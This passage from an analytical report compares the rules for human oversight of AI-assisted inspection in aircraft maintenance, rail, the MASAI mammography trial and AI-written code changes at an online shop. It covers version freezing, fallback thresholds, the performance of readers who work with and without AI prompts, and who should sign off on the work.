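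3. Freeze the version. Under ENIQ's method, every technical change goes back to the qualification body, while a purely editorial change only has to be traceable. The published account of Pratt & Whitney's newly acquired borescope software does not mention retesting after updates.

4. Watch false calls and defect rates in service. ENIQ recommends the first, and the rail waiver requires figures on the second. In its decision letter, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) also asks for a monthly list of derailments, missed inspections and evidence that the measuring system was working. The agency may run its own geometry cars over the same lines and compare the data, which could expose misses that the railroad's reports cannot. Borescope makers publish neither false-call rates nor defect rates.

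5. Restore human inspection when a limit is crossed. Only the rail waiver sets a number, and the number has a flaw. It counts the defects that the system finds, so if a sensor became less sensitive, the count would fall and the railroad could keep its reduced inspections. A field that copies the idea also needs a limit on the tool's own performance, such as the share of planted defects it misses.

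6. Name a signer who has time, information and authority to refuse. The maintenance release provides the authority, but certifying staff who receive a clean report have no information about a missed crack. Jungenthal's paperwork denied its inspectors the time. A signer who lacks all three is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

A system can also return to older methods case by case, before anything has gone wrong. EASA's *Concept Paper* describes software that calculates the spacing between landing aircraft. For each combination of conditions, such as wind and aircraft type, the developers check whether the learned model meets its error targets on separate data. Where it doesn't, the software uses a more cautious calculation without machine learning. An inspection program could similarly send unfamiliar materials or poor images straight to a person.

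Restoring human inspection also requires people who can still do it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The review treats this as an early signal, because the study compared two three-month periods and the patients may have differed. Still, a railroad or airline that plans to fall back on its inspectors should keep testing them without the software.

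### Breast-cancer screening as a test of the rules

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which scans needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

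The software, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The trial's publications call this triage, but it is safer than what maintenance inspectors would mean by the word, because software alone never cleared a scan.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas but hid the marks until the radiologist had finished a first reading. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

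The researchers counted missed cancers by following the women for two years and recording interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

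| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

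AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false calls. The 44% refers to readings, not hours, so the percentage of time saved could be larger or smaller.

The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the interval-cancer result. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

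The last row of the table also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the following two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and finding them early may help those women, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

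MASAI follows most of the six rules. The researchers defined the AI's role, used one version of the software throughout and tested it together with the radiologists. They could not plant tumours, so they relied on biopsies and follow-up to establish which women had cancer. Scans that the software failed to process went to ordinary double reading. This returned individual cases to human inspection, but the published accounts give no limit on misses or false calls that would have ended AI-supported reading altogether.

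The radiologists also had real authority. The researchers told them to call back women whose scans were in the extra-high-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They called back only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that the radiologists' decisions kept false calls down. They probably did, though the percentage alone doesn't show how many of the dismissed scans contained a cancer.

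The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score first, expecting them to make fewer false calls on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But radiologists who expect to find nothing could also miss the few cancers among the low-scoring scans. Other trials have had radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one of these, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan and a high AI score sent it to a group discussion even if neither had flagged it. That design keeps the readers independent of the AI but loses the saving in readings.

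Hospitals that now copy MASAI should check which version they are buying. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one commercial model on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that installed the newer version could not assume it would get MASAI's results, even though that version looks better, because it would send different scans to a second reader.

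### What medicine has measured and maintenance has not

Unlike MASAI, none of the maintenance cases included a randomised comparison of inspectors with and without software during routine work, or followed the parts that passed to count how many missed defects turned up later in each group.

Medicine has also tested how well people perform when the software misses something. In a study cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading without prompts, but only 39% when reading with them. The sample was small and contained far more AI errors than normal screening would. A similar experiment in aviation could settle whether an aircraft inspector who has seen the software's marks still counts as an independent check.

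Airlines could copy that experiment fairly cheaply with stored images of known damage. The follow-up would be harder. MASAI needed about 100,000 women even though roughly seven or eight in every 1,000 had a cancer that doctors found at screening or in the next two years. Dangerous cracks are much rarer, so a single airline might wait decades for a clear answer. Whenever an inspection finds a large crack, the airline could instead review the saved data, estimate the crack's size at the previous inspection, and record a miss if inspectors should have found it then.

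Maintenance and medicine could borrow from each other. Maintenance has an advantage over medicine because engineers can put a known crack into a test piece, and nobody can do the equivalent to a patient.

### The conditions behind the rules

The six rules work well in NDT partly because people can define a defect, make one for a trial and verify it physically. ENIQ notes that a qualification body may have to cut test pieces open to score the results objectively. The task must also be stable. A procedure's certificate can last indefinitely only because the reactor, the weld and the equipment change little between inspections.

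Somebody also has to be able to stop the work. When regulations require an inspection, the regulator authorises it, using ENIQ's certificate only as evidence. The FRA can pause a railroad's waiver. Where no regulator has set requirements, ENIQ suggests that the plant operator could take over the regulator's duties. This arrangement is weaker because the organisation deciding whether to stop would also bear the cost of stopping.

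Breast screening lacks one of these conditions, since doctors cannot create the defect on purpose. The researchers made up for it with a very large trial and two years of follow-up. They could do this because a biopsy can confirm a cancer and the task hardly changed during the trial.

### Approving AI-written software changes

Software companies face a similar decision when AI writes changes to their code, but with fewer of these conditions. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in a week, including a six-hour one that stopped millions of customers from checking out, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement,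 that only one of the incidents it had reviewed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

Suppose an online shop adopts that requirement. An AI agent writes changes to the checkout program, and a senior engineer must approve each one before customers use it.

The test on hidden known defects mostly fails for software changes. The shop can plant faults in some changes and count how many the engineer catches, which would show whether the engineer is reading carefully. But if the engineer catches 29 of 29 planted pricing errors, the result applies only to pricing errors of that kind. Software faults have no common measure of size, like crack length, so the shop cannot calculate an a90/95 or argue that anyone who finds a small fault will find a larger one. Whether something is a fault may also depend on what the shop meant the program to do.

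Freezing the model version transfers only partly. The shop can fix the version and record it with each change. But every approved change alters the program that the next change must fit into, so a trial result goes out of date even if the model stays the same.

The shop can still define the agent's role, for example by letting it edit page layouts but not payment code. It can also count failed changes and customer complaints, although a security hole may stay hidden until someone exploits it. Those counts are useful only if the shop records which changes AI wrote or influenced. The dispute over Amazon's outages shows how hard AI's role can be to establish afterwards.

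An online shop could also return work to people when its agent reaches a set limit. Software has an advantage over aircraft because the shop can release a change to a few customers first and often undo it within minutes. However, no regulator watches most online shops, so managers would have to stop the agent themselves while it was saving them money. They should therefore set the limit before they start and give the decision to stop the agent to someone whose targets do not depend on its output.

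Naming a signer is the easiest rule to adopt and probably the hardest to make effective. A radiologist can check a marked spot quickly, but an engineer checking a software change may have to work through much of the problem again. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* offers a similar difficulty in checking as a hypothesis to explain a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If the hypothesis is right, having a good model does not make people good at checking its work.

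The engineer also needs enough time to review each change thoroughly. An agent could write far more changes in a day than one person can review that way, so the shop would have to hold back the unreviewed changes or appoint more reviewers.
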